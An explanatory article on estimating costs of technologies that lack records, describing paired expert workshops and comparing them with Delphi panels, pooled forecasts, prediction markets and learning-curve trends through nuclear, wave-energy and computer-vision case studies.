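# Estimating hard-to-measure technology costs with paired expert workshops and a consensus model

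## Costs that nobody has recorded, and a method for estimating them

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking people who know a subject what they believe about an unknown quantity, usually as a range with probabilities attached. Analysts use it when they lack records, for instance to estimate the cost of a reactor that nobody has built yet. Paired workshops are a form of elicitation for estimating the cost of a technology. At the first of two meetings, the experts draw a process diagram showing the steps needed to produce or install the technology, their order, their inputs and the loops back for repeated work. At the second, they turn the diagram into a consensus model, a single cost formula whose structure they all accept even where they dispute the numbers. There is no standard protocol under this name. The method draws on expert elicitation, cost engineering, forecasting research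 and group model building, in which the people who know a system draw it and quantify it together.

### Why some costs are missing

An estimator can look up the price of a camera, but not the price of a working inspection system for a particular production line, because no one sells that as a standard item. Much of the cost is the wages of the engineers who fit the parts together, and the firm's accounts may never separate those hours from the rest of the payroll. The owner of a finished system has little reason to publish what it cost and some reason to hide the figure from rivals and future suppliers.

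Other technologies have hardly any finished projects. *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, by Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, gives carbon capture and new battery chemistries as examples. These technologies have too few recorded costs to fit a reliable trend line, and a trend line also assumes that past trends will continue.

Another problem is that a question about total cost requires one expert to know both the technology and its economics. Verdolini and colleagues point out that the people who understand an energy technology deeply may not be the people who understand its economics. Svanberg, Li and colleagues had a similar problem in *Beyond AI Exposure*, when they estimated the cost of automating some 400 visual tasks, such as checking trays and reading X-rays. They surveyed people familiar with each job, who could say roughly how often a worker makes mistakes but mostly knew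 little about AI. Several pilot surveys did not produce reliable answers on how complex each task would be for a machine, so the researchers judged that themselves. They call the survey a compromise, since ideally each task would have had an expert who knew both the work and the AI.

### One project's bill, applied to 420 tasks

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how much visual work US firms could profitably hand to computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The cost of the engineers who build and maintain such a system was missing, so the study used a figure from one project. In that project, IBM built a deep-learning system for a client to forecast time series, which means predicting the next values in a run of dated figures. The project cost $1,765,000 to implement and $242,840 a year to maintain.

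Li and colleagues raised both figures by about 21.5% to account for wage growth since early 2018, bringing them to roughly $2.14 million and $295,000. They assumed the system would last five years and discounted later years at 5%. The result is a fixed engineering cost of $3,486,090 for each of the 420 tasks in the study. That total counts each year's maintenance at the start of the year, but the formula in the same appendix counts it at the end, which would give about $3.42 million. A truck driver's vehicle check, which they break into about 20 yes-or-no judgements, has the same engineering cost as a zoologist's sorting of animals into 500 species.

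Svanberg and colleagues had already used the two IBM figures, which came from a 2021 case study by Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher and co-author of both later papers. They also listed the staffing behind the figures, alongside their own "bare-bones" alternative for cases where a ready-made model is nearly good enough and data and computing are free.

| | IBM forecasting project | Bare-bones alternative |
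| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff for the six-month build | 6 IBM engineers full time, 4 client engineers at 80%, 1 subject expert at 5% | 2 engineers at 80%, 1 subject expert at 5% |
| Build cost | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Staff for maintenance | 4 client engineers at 30%, 1 subject expert at 1.42% | 2 engineers at 30%, 1 subject expert at 1.42% |
| Maintenance per year | $242,840 | $122,840 |
| Five years, discounted at 5% | about $2.87 million | about $0.72 million |

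Each IBM engineer cost $40,000 a month and each client engineer $16,666. At the client's rate, the same hours would have reduced the build cost to about $925,000, so nearly half of the headline figure comes from IBM's higher rate for six engineers.

Svanberg and colleagues defend borrowing the IBM figure by arguing that it reflects the complexity of engineering projects in general, which need not vary much with the task. They also tried engineering costs from a fifth of the IBM figure to double it. In their base case, firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for 23% of the pay for visual tasks. No change to a single cost assumption raised that share above 33%, though the bare-bones case raised it to 49%. I think that much uncertainty is tolerable in a rough estimate for a whole economy.

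 For one factory deciding whether to build, the gap between $0.72 million and $2.87 million can settle the matter.

Adjusting for wages also doesn't account for the differences between forecasting and inspection on a factory line. A forecasting system reads dated records, while an inspection system needs cameras, lamps, mountings and a way to push bad parts off the belt. Neither paper's formula has a separate term for this equipment. In the survey behind Svanberg and colleagues' data costs, the example of "very cheap" image collection is a camera above a conveyor belt, and they priced that category at half a cent per image. Data from a single project, however well documented, also can't show whether the next one might cost half as much or three times as much.

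### Ranges, elicitation and two ways of combining judgements

A subjective probability range expresses a person's uncertainty in numbers. An electrician who looks over an old house might give $8,000, $12,000 and $25,000 as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the cost of rewiring it. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that the cost will be below $8,000 and a one in ten chance that it will be above $25,000. The range is wider above the median than below it because problems hidden behind the plaster tend to raise the cost.

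To elicit that range, an interviewer might start with the extremes, ask the expert to explain what went wrong in the $25,000 house, and only then ask for the middle figure. Verdolini and colleagues report that some energy studies put extreme scenarios first so that experts are less influenced by present conditions. They also pass on the argument that elicitation helps the expert form a range, rather than just recording one she already had.

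Now suppose two more electricians give middle figures of $11,000 and $22,000. Mathematical aggregation, or pooling, combines the three figures with a formula, so the electricians don't need to agree. The average is $15,000 and the median is $12,000. In behavioural aggregation, the electricians talk until they settle on one figure. They may learn that the $22,000 includes replastering and the other two figures don't, which they couldn't learn from a formula. They may also defer to whoever talks longest. Verdolini and colleagues find no consensus on which approach is best.

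Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three features of the method: anonymous answers, repeated rounds with controlled feedback between them, and a statistical summary of the last round as the group's answer. A panel of electricians, for example, would never meet. Each would fill in a form, see a summary of everyone's figures, and fill it in again. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose figure lies outside the middle half of the answers is invited to defend or reconsider it.

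The Delphi method began in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The report stayed top secret for ten years. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) then described the experiment in a management journal, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. Industry adopted the method for technology forecasts during the 1960s. RAND later published Sackman's (1974) *Delphi Assessment*, which judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The method remains in use, and Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND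 Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, present it mainly as a way to develop a consensus that can serve as evidence. In the 1960s and 1970s, decision analysts developed formal methods of eliciting expert judgement for decisions about extreme events, such as whether to seed hurricanes with silver iodide. Energy researchers later used these methods to estimate costs. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* combines 16 elicitations, with 169 experts, on what five energy technologies would cost in 2030. Group model building developed separately, from system dynamics, the computer simulation of feedback in organisations. In the 1980s, system dynamics practitioners began having clients build the diagrams themselves.

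### The method in six steps

The running example and all its figures are invented. A manufacturer wants to know what it would cost to build a camera system that inspects the parts on one factory line, and to run it for five years. None of the four experts involved could price the whole system alone. The plant's production engineer knows the line and what an hour's stoppage costs, a machine-vision supplier knows cameras and lighting, a machine-learning engineer knows how many images a model needs, and the quality manager knows which scratches matter.

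1. Frame the question. Verdolini and colleagues cite a "clarity test": everyone must be able to agree, once the event has happened, on what the figure turned out to be. "The cost of automated inspection" fails it. "Everything the plant spends on the system, in 2026 dollars, from approval to the end of the fifth year of operation" comes much closer, once the organisers settle whether lost production counts. They also have to fix the conditions, such as the number of parts per hour and the share of defects the system must catch. Each condition left open is one more thing for the experts to guess at, though spelling out every condition makes for a long list of questions.

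2. Take private estimates. Before the first meeting each expert writes down a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the total, without hearing anyone else's. These figures will be rough, since each person is guessing at the parts that belong to the others. They show how far apart the experts stood at the start, and they preserve opinions that a confident colleague might otherwise talk out of existence.

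3. Draw the diagram. In the first workshop the experts set out the steps from site survey to routine operation, including loops such as the return from a failed trial to the collection of more images. A facilitator, who runs the meeting and is not there to supply estimates, keeps money out of the discussion for the time being. People who disagree about a total often turn out to have different steps in mind.

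4. Build the model. In the second workshop each step on the diagram becomes a term in a formula, typically a quantity times a price, and a loop becomes a number of repetitions. The experts then put ranges on the terms they know about. Ordinary elicitations also break costs into parts, as most of the energy studies did, but there the analysts usually decide on the parts before the experts see the questions. Here the experts do it, and they can object when a step is missing. This takes up more of their time, and it exposes them to each other's influence.

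5. Combine the remaining disagreements. Some disputes disappear when two people find that they meant different things by "installation". Others are real: the supplier may expect two rounds of retraining a year and the machine-learning engineer six. For those the organisers can pool the ranges with a formula, or run the model once with each expert's figure and show both totals. Some specialists in elicitation would rather not merge the experts' views at all, because the person who has to decide should see the disagreement.

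6. Test and report. A second group can repeat the exercise without seeing the first group's results; two such groups are parallel panels, and a wide gap between their totals is a warning that the answer depends on who was in the room. The organisers can also set resolvable questions, whose answers will become known, and score the experts on them. The supplier's formal quotation might arrive within weeks, long before anyone knows the five-year total. The final report gives the range, the formula behind it and the private estimates from the second step, so that a reader can see what the workshops changed.

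## Choosing between interviews, workshops, pooled forecasts and cost trends

The manufacturer in the running example has four ways to estimate what its inspection system would cost. It can interview the experts one at a time and keep their answers separate. It can bring them together, as paired workshops do. It can use a formula to pool figures from people who never meet. Or it can use past costs of such systems instead of opinion and extend the trend.

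An interviewer can spend an afternoon exploring one expert's reasoning without colleagues influencing the answers. In a workshop, experts can revise their estimates as they learn from each other. For example, a machine-vision supplier might change his installation estimate after hearing that the production line stops for only one weekend a year. Pooled forecasts can include dozens of people at little extra cost. A cost trend uses recorded prices, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the calculation.

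All the methods that rely on experts are slow to prepare. *Energy technology expert elicitations for policy* reviews a series of elicitations by research groups at Harvard and at the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei, an Italian institute. Each set of questions took three to five months to develop, whether the experts then answered in person, by post or online. After that stage, online surveys saved money. By a rough and deliberately cautious estimate, surveying 11 experts online cost at least 40% less than visiting the same number.

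### Will anyone learn the answer?

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus collect a probability from each forecaster on resolvable questions, such as "Will the supplier's formal quotation come in below $400,000?", and score it once the answer is known. After enough questions, the organisers can see whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time and give those people more weight. Forecasters see their scores too, and those who were overconfident can widen their ranges.

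A prediction market similarly combines forecasts, but through trading. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the quotation comes in below $400,000 and nothing otherwise. Someone who puts the chance at 60% can expect to gain by buying at 45 cents, which pushes the price up. The price then serves as a rough estimate of the traders' combined probability, and traders who are often wrong lose money and so have less influence on it.

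Forecasting platforms and prediction markets can't settle a question until the outcome is known. The five-year cost of the inspection system won't be known until about 2032, too late for a manager deciding now whose estimate to believe. If the estimate is high and the firm drops the project, the cost will never be known, and a market would have to refund every bet. The projects that go ahead are a biased sample, because firms build when the estimate looks low, and some estimates look low because they are wrong. A market on this cost would also be tiny, since only four people know enough to trade, and one of them is the supplier, who sets part of the system's price.

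This limits what the manufacturer can conclude from the recent success of AI forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that forecast without human help. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In the individual rankings, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap has closed similarly on another benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have unusually good forecasting records.

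For estimating costs, the tie in Wilson's post matters less than the result for a team of all 274 bots, which scored 12.08 points below the professionals. That was far worse than the ten best bots, which the organisers could pick only because they had scores.

An AI forecast of the supplier's quotation is cheap and probably good. An AI model will also estimate the five-year total, but nobody has scores to show whether to trust that estimate. A good record on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter is some sign of careful reasoning, but it doesn't measure how well the model estimates the cost of engineering hours at a plant whose accounts it has never seen. The same is true of a human forecaster with an excellent record and no knowledge of the factory.

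### Experts against cost trends

The usual trend model for technology costs is the learning curve. It goes back to Theodore Wright, who observed in 1936 that the labour and materials needed to build an aeroplane fell as cumulative production rose. In its simplest form:

cost at x units = starting cost × (x ÷ starting units)^(−b)

Here x is the number of units manufacturers have ever made, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), which is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 20%, a part that cost $100 when manufacturers had made 1,000 of them costs $80 at 2,000 and $64 at 4,000. In the general form of Moore's law that forecasters use, the cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each year, however many units manufacturers make.

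In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The study compared trend models only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people who know a technology can beat them.

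*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares past expert elicitations and model-based forecasts with observed costs for six energy technologies. The researchers used four models, each based on either deployment or time, to forecast each technology's 2019 cost as of various earlier years. The longest forecast covered ten years.

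The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study from an Italian climate research centre, the models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies. Both approaches' medians were above the actual 2019 cost for five of the six. When the researchers forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts again tended to give narrower ranges than the models.

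How much this counts against experts depends on the technology. The six are all energy technologies whose costs fell together during a period of strong policy support, so they provide fewer than six independent tests. Some elicited ranges did contain the observed value. The comparison could also include only technologies that had already been built and priced, and trend models work best for these. For emerging technologies, experts are often the only source, according to the CMCC account.

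Expert forecasts of wind power costs reflected a large decline only after it had happened. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, repeated a 2015 survey five years later. The new panel expected 2050 costs to be about half what the earlier panel had predicted, largely because costs had fallen so much in between.

Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021) describe many weaknesses of trend models in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* Analysts often have to use prices in place of costs, and prices also change with competition. The learning rate depends on which years and countries the analyst picks. For solar panels, published rates range from 10% to 47%. After three doublings of production, a $1,000 system would cost $729 at the low rate and $149 at the high one. Gambhir and colleagues also note that forecasters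 in the past decade expected nuclear costs to fall more than they did and offshore wind costs to fall less than they did, so there is no standard correction.

Even with a firm learning rate, a cost forecast depends on which producers are assumed to learn from each other. *The structure of technological learning* examines this for electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen. An analyst can assume that every manufacturer learns from every other, or that each region or variant learns mostly from its own production. Both assumptions are defensible, and they lead to materially different costs at the same learning rate.

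A forecast from a learning curve also needs a forecast of production. *From Sputnik to Starship* forecasts that the cost of lifting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $1,600 at the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. Its central case assumes that payload to orbit grows by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010, and a different growth rate would give a different price. Launch costs have a long record, but the inspection system has no such record, so its learning curve would have no starting point and no count of units.

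*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert and colleagues, 2024) also combines the two approaches, by asking experts about something other than cost. Experts rated how complex each component's design was and how much customising it needed, and the researchers turned those ratings into learning rates using the record of other technologies. Applied to solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the method gave cost ranges that overlapped the observed costs by 83% to 100%. This is a weak test, since a wide enough range overlaps almost anything, and the method still needs a starting cost. But it rests on the sound idea that experts are better at answering questions about their own work than at estimating a total cost far removed from it. Paired workshops use the same idea when they ask the supplier about cameras and the engineer about stoppages.

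The manufacturer can use both cost trends and expert estimates for the factory line. It should use the price histories that exist for cameras and computing, but it has only experts to rely on for the hours of fitting and testing, which have no such histories.

### Sixty nuclear experts and a workshop in Venice

Organisers who use expert estimates also have to decide whether the experts should speak to each other, and when. In *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy*, Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues (2012) collected answers from each expert privately, then held a workshop after which the experts could revise them. They knew of earlier studies that had used a preliminary workshop to help design the survey, but of none that had held a workshop after the individual answers to allow revisions.

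In the summer and autumn of 2010, 30 US and 30 European nuclear experts each spent two to five hours on an online questionnaire. Under several levels of public research spending, they forecast the overnight capital cost in 2030 of three classes of reactor: the large water-cooled designs already on the market, the next generation of designs, and small modular reactors of under 300 megawatts. Overnight capital cost is the price of building a plant as if it went up in a single night, excluding interest and the owner's own costs. Each expert gave a best estimate and a range, and the software drew the range on the screen.

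If research funding stayed at its current level, nearly all the experts expected the large existing designs to cost $3,000 to $6,000 per kilowatt in 2030, with ranges that typically ran from $2,000 to $8,000. Only five of the 60 expected a next-generation reactor to be cheaper in 2030 than the existing designs were at the time. Compared with experts in public institutions, academics gave medians about $900 per kilowatt lower and industry experts about $460 higher, so any average of the 60 depends on who was invited.

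In April 2011, 18 of the 60 experts met in Venice for a day and a half. The organisers showed them the first-stage results one topic at a time and moderated a discussion of each. After each discussion, the experts could privately change their answers on a sheet. Anadón and colleagues explain that collecting answers privately first avoids social pressure and suits detailed numbers, while an open discussion afterwards can help people move away from their own starting points.

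The meeting took a lot of expert time. Eighteen people met for a day and a half, which is about 216 hours at eight hours a day, not counting travel. The online survey had taken between 120 and 300 hours in total for all 60 participants.

*Energy technology expert elicitations for policy*, which covers the same exercise, reports that the cost and performance estimates did not change substantially and that very few experts asked to revise anything. The experts did add to their research goals, giving more priority to small reactors, safety and resistance to weapons proliferation. The European experts also recommended more money for sodium-cooled fast reactors and for fuels and materials.

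The discussion was more useful for finding out how experts had interpreted the questions. One question concerned a "major" release of radioactivity. Some experts thought the Fukushima accident would count, while others had in mind something larger, with more direct casualties. When they recommended research budgets, some were thinking mainly of climate change and others also of proliferation or hydrogen production. The organisers believe that individual elicitations alone would not have revealed these differences. That may be too strong, because their individual stage was an online form. A good interviewer who asked experts what they had in mind might have caught some of the differences without a workshop.

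The organisers took the unchanged cost estimates as a sign that the online questionnaire had worked. That is plausible, but there are less flattering explanations. People tend to stand by a number they have written down, even when they can change it privately. The Venice experts also compared finished answers instead of building a cost formula together, so they had little new information to base a revision on. Anadón and colleagues suspect that some of the original answers came more from the history of nuclear costs and the mood of the industry than from working through what each component might cost. Discussing totals would probably not change such answers.

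The Fukushima accident happened in March 2011, between the survey and the workshop. By the time the 18 experts reviewed their answers, they had heard both their colleagues' arguments and weeks of news about the disaster. They made few changes to their research budgets and only modest ones to their projections of nuclear growth. If the discussion had lowered a cost estimate while the accident raised it, the two effects could have left the estimate unchanged. The added emphasis on safety could have come from either the discussion or the accident. To separate the two influences, the organisers would have needed a second group of experts who revised their answers after the accident without attending the workshop.

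The study also cannot show whether the survey or the workshop was more accurate. The forecasts are for 2030, and even then many will have no real cost to compare with, because each expert estimated the cost of the design he thought most viable, assuming governments spent a stated amount on research. Since the estimates hardly changed between the survey and the workshop, even a perfect record of 2030 costs could barely show which was more accurate.

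### The opposite order, for wave energy

In *Expert Elicitation for Wave Energy LCOE Futures*, Baca, Philip and colleagues (2022) at a US government laboratory set out to estimate the levelised cost of electricity from waves. This is the average revenue per kilowatt-hour that a plant needs to recover its building and running costs. In October 2019 they held a workshop with a few industry representatives. Participants wrote down preliminary figures only after small groups had discussed what drives the cost and reported back.

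The pandemic prevented the second workshop, so the organisers held four webinars between April 2020 and January 2021 and collected the final figures in a spreadsheet. The early sessions improved the questions. After experts commented on the form's length and format, the organisers revised it and made an explanatory video. Some participants dropped out, and the organisers received eight completed forms.

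Even after much discussion, the eight experts' estimates of what wave power would cost in 2020 ranged from $0.35 to $0.85 per kilowatt-hour, with a mean of $0.57. No commercial wave farm existed, so they had to imagine the best available device in a 100-megawatt array. Four pictured a point absorber, a buoy-like device that moves with the waves, three an oscillating water column, which uses the waves to push air through a turbine, and one a submerged device driven by changes in pressure. Some of the spread must come from pricing different machines. For 2050, the estimates in the conservative case ranged from $0.06 to $0.25. The experts agreed that costs would fall, and Baca and colleagues stress strong agreement on future cost reductions, but the spread of the answers grew from about a third of the mean for 2020 to nearly half for 2050.

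The drawback of this order is that nobody knows what the experts believed before they talked. Two experts might give the same figure because both know the subject or because they discussed it in October 2019. The spreadsheet also came with some default values filled in, which made it harder to tell why experts agreed. Baca and colleagues also concede that published cost estimates may have influenced the answers.

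The two studies suggest starting with a short meeting about definitions, with no figures mentioned, if the experts can't yet say what they are pricing. The experts should then give private estimates before discussing amounts, because estimates unaffected by that discussion can't be collected afterwards. After that, they can argue and revise their figures in private. Paired workshops follow this order if the organisers settle the definition in writing and collect private totals before the first workshop.

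A manufacturer that skips the early totals saves perhaps an hour of each expert's time. But if the workshops produce a figure of $1.5 million, the manufacturer cannot tell whether four experts independently started near that figure or three of them followed the fourth.

### What the controlled experiments found

Laboratory experiments have compared several ways of combining people's judgements, with correct answers to check against, which the nuclear and wave studies did not have. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, reviewed the experiments that include the Delphi method.

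Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two, and in another study the result depended on the task. (The chapter's abstract lists only one tie.) Compared with simple averages of estimates from people who had not interacted, Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two.

The 12 to two count is weaker evidence for Delphi than it looks. In five of the 12 studies, accuracy increased significantly from one round to the next, but two of those five may report the same data. In another five, Delphi was more accurate only in most cases, or by a margin that could be due to chance. In the last two, it was more accurate under some conditions but not others. Many of the comparisons also used the panel's own first round as the "simple average". That is reasonable, but people who know they'll see each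 other's answers may take more care from the start. Rowe and Wright say that the gains are not always large and that the time and expense of running a Delphi may outweigh them.

*Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2011) tested the four methods on ten factual questions with percentages as answers. The study had 227 participants, with 11 groups using each method. In a nominal group, people write down estimates, discuss them and then estimate again on their own. Overall, the four methods did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi beat the ordinary meeting on two questions and matched it on eight, while the prediction market beat the meeting on none and lost on three. Delphi was also more accurate than a simple average of the participants' own earlier estimates, but nominal groups and markets improved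 little on that average. Participants liked the meetings best and the markets least, which matters somewhat if a firm needs the same experts back for a second workshop.

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) offer the best case for group discussion. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, they asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer, then answered alone again. The average of the groups' agreed answers was substantially more accurate than the average of the first individual answers. As few as four group answers did better than thousands of individual ones. For cost estimates, this favours parallel panels over one large meeting, since the groups in the experiment never heard one another.

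Averaging people's guesses can be less reliable for the cost of a factory line than for the height of the Eiffel Tower. The tower's height has been measured, and most adults know something relevant, such as how tall a storey is. Some guess too high and others too low, so averaging cancels much of the error. Engineers pricing a new system may all forget the same thing, such as the weeks of retraining after a change of supplier. Averaging doesn't cancel an error that everyone makes, and a group can discuss the estimate for an hour without noticing it.

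Some differences between these experiments and real workshops favour workshops. Graefe and Armstrong chose a task on which no participant held information that the others lacked. Sharing such information is the main reason for bringing a production engineer and a machine-learning engineer together, so their experiment left out a workshop's main intended benefit. Similarly, many of the Delphi studies used students and almanac questions, and gave participants averages without reasons. Rowe and Wright found in an earlier experiment of their own that people improved most when they saw one another's reasons. They also note that people in real groups care about the outcome and know each other's strengths, and conjecture that this may make a meeting more useful than it appears in laboratory studies.

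The few results on expertise and task suggest caution about using panels outside their own fields or for forecasts. In 1971, Jolson and Rossow put questions to panels of computing staff and naval personnel, which became more accurate over Delphi rounds in their own fields and less accurate outside them. In a 1975 study by Klaus Brockhoff, Delphi did better than a meeting on almanac questions but worse on forecasts, although the forecasts may have been harder. Rowe and Wright cite evidence that experts are more useful for judging how things stand now than for predicting change. On this evidence, a panel should estimate this year's cost of fitting cameras to a line more accurately than the price of a reactor two decades away.

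The experiments provide reasonable evidence for private estimates, anonymous revision and the use of several separate groups, though mostly on easier questions than a cost. They did not test the step that distinguishes paired workshops, in which the experts build one cost formula together. Rowe and Wright recommend Delphi in particular when experts live far apart or when their disagreements are likely to turn personal.

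The inspection system belongs in the fourth row of the table below, because no single person can price it and nobody has records of similar lines. Its cameras belong in the second row, and the supplier's quotation belongs in the first.

| The estimator's situation | Start with | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The answer will come out within months, and there are many similar questions to score | Pooled forecasts from people or AI models, with more weight on those who score well | The scores say little about costs that never come out |
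| Several years of recorded costs exist for much the same product | A cost trend with a wide range, and a few experts to say what could break it | Depends on the learning rate, the forecast of production and the assumptions about who learns from whom |
| No useful records, but each expert can price the whole job | Separate interviews, then pooling | Experts may be pricing different things, and a formula won't reveal it |
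| No useful records, and each expert knows only part of the job | Paired workshops, with private totals first | Costly in expert time, and the experts influence each other |
| Knowledge is split, but the experts can't meet or won't argue openly | A Delphi exercise that shares written reasons as well as averages | Slow, and misunderstandings are harder to clear up in writing |
| The decision is large, and there are enough experts for two groups | Parallel panels, each running its own paired workshops | Roughly doubles the cost, and both panels can share the same blind spot |

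## Selecting the experts and collecting their private estimates

The organisers have to define the cost measure before the experts write down any estimates. The two-stage nuclear study uses overnight cost, which leaves out interest during construction. Suppose a design has an overnight cost of $5,000 per kilowatt, and the builder spends the money evenly and borrows at 7% a year. With interest, the total on opening day is about $6,170 per kilowatt if construction takes six years and about $7,150 if it takes ten. If the estimates included interest, two engineers who agreed completely about concrete and labour could still differ by nearly $1,000 per kilowatt because one of them expected delays.

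The overnight convention removes that disagreement by leaving out interest during construction. Interest is still a cost, so whoever uses the estimates adds it back later, applying the same interest rate and construction time to every expert's figure.

A shared definition also lets researchers combine studies. Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, could pool three elicitations because all three collected estimates of overnight cost in 2030, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* converted estimates for five technologies to a cost per unit of energy, but the solar figures covered the whole cost of the electricity and the nuclear figures covered only the capital. The researchers could therefore compare the widths of the experts' ranges across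 technologies, but not the costs themselves.

For the inspection system, the organisers might fill in the definition like this.

| To settle | Definition | What could happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | Total dollars spent, with later years at full value | One expert discounts future spending and another doesn't |
| Scale | One line, 1,200 parts an hour | Someone prices a trial on a single station |
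| Place | The existing line in the manufacturer's own plant | Someone assumes a new building with room for the cameras |
| Dates | From approval in January 2027 to the end of the fifth year of operation | Someone stops counting when the system starts work |
| Currency year | 2026 dollars | Some experts add inflation |
| Included | The plant's own staff hours, retraining, production lost during installation | The supplier counts only what he will invoice |
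| Left out | Interest, and wages saved on human inspectors | Someone gives a net cost |
| Performance | Catches 98 of every 100 parts that the quality manager would reject | Someone prices a cheap system that misses scratches |

Five of the structured expert elicitation (SEE) guidelines in *Review of SEE guidelines* recommend asking about observable quantities, and the clarity test in effect requires this too.

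*Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Meyer and Booker's 1990 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a US Army project in which experts had to judge whether the army should export a certain technology. The question left out how many units the buyer had requested, which the experts wanted to know, so the organisers told them all to assume four to six.

Meyer and Booker recommend first testing the questions on at least one advisory expert, preferably more. In one of their own projects, a single adviser helped them design an answer scale for judging how well a computer program reproduced an experiment. The scale treated poor agreement as a fault in the program, but several of the experts who had to use it objected that the experiment itself might have gone wrong.

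### Whom to invite, and how many

The organisers can start with a rough list of the steps, from site survey to routine operation, and write beside each one the name of somebody who has done it. The list only has to show which steps still lack an expert, since the experts will draw the real diagram later. Meyer and Booker count people as experts only at the level of detail the question requires. For example, someone who knows the different types of reactor may not know how often a particular pipe bursts.

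People who do the work and people who manage or buy it tend to know different things. A technician may remember spending three nights getting rid of a reflection, while the manager who paid for the last few projects may know how far the final bills exceeded the quotations. *Health Opportunity Costs*, an elicitation about what health spending achieves in Britain's National Health Service, aimed to recruit a similar mix of 20 clinicians, with at least two from each clinical area, and 20 people from policy organisations.

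Having two people for each area is a good rule for a cost workshop too. Each of the manufacturer's four experts is the only source for one part of the cost, so nobody can challenge the supplier on camera prices. A second machine-vision engineer with nothing to sell to this plant would help more than a fifth person estimating the total cost.

For face-to-face meetings, Meyer and Booker recommend five to nine experts per interviewer. They think fewer than five are unlikely to bring enough diversity, and that with more than nine the interviewer can't draw out each person's thinking or control the group.

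Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, provide some evidence on how many experts to recruit. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups, asked them 14 questions about coming events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at one reef, and later checked the answers to 13 of them. About a quarter of the participants dropped out between rounds, leaving 58 people in groups of five to nine. The average of all 58 was no more accurate than a typical group's average. To allow for dropouts, Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 12 people per group.

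These numbers don't transfer directly to paired workshops. Every participant in the reef study answered every question, so extra people mainly helped to cancel out errors. A cost workshop needs extra people to cover the steps, so its size should follow from the list of steps. If that calls for many more than nine people, the organisers can divide them into parallel panels that each cover every step. With four experts, the manufacturer is below the recommended range, and if one withdraws, nobody is left who knows that expert's part of the job.

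Reputation is a poor guide to who will estimate well. In the reef study, years of experience, self-rated knowledge, job title, age and type of employer did not predict accuracy. When Hemming and colleagues asked participants to name experts, nobody named the most accurate participants. The participants named 85 men and 37 women, but the women's 80% ranges contained the true value 81% of the time, compared with 61% for the men's, partly because the women gave wider ranges. The women's best guesses were also slightly more accurate.

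This result is a reason to be wary of choosing among qualified people by their standing, but it doesn't mean that anyone can price a camera installation. The reef questions concerned quantities that agencies monitor regularly, and some participants looked up past data. Nobody can look up what it takes to refit this factory line. Meyer and Booker point out another drawback of nominations, which is that critics may suspect people of naming colleagues who share their views. They suggest combining nominations with other criteria, such as equal numbers from universities, industry and government.

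The organisers should also ask each expert to declare any interest in the answer. The supplier gains if a low estimate persuades the manufacturer to go ahead. The machine-learning engineer may want the project for her own career, and the quality manager may fear for his inspectors' jobs. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a report on elicitation in health care, notes that people invested in an outcome can give distorted judgements even without an explicit conflict of interest. It adds that very little is known about what makes a good expert, beyond having as few such conflicts as possible.

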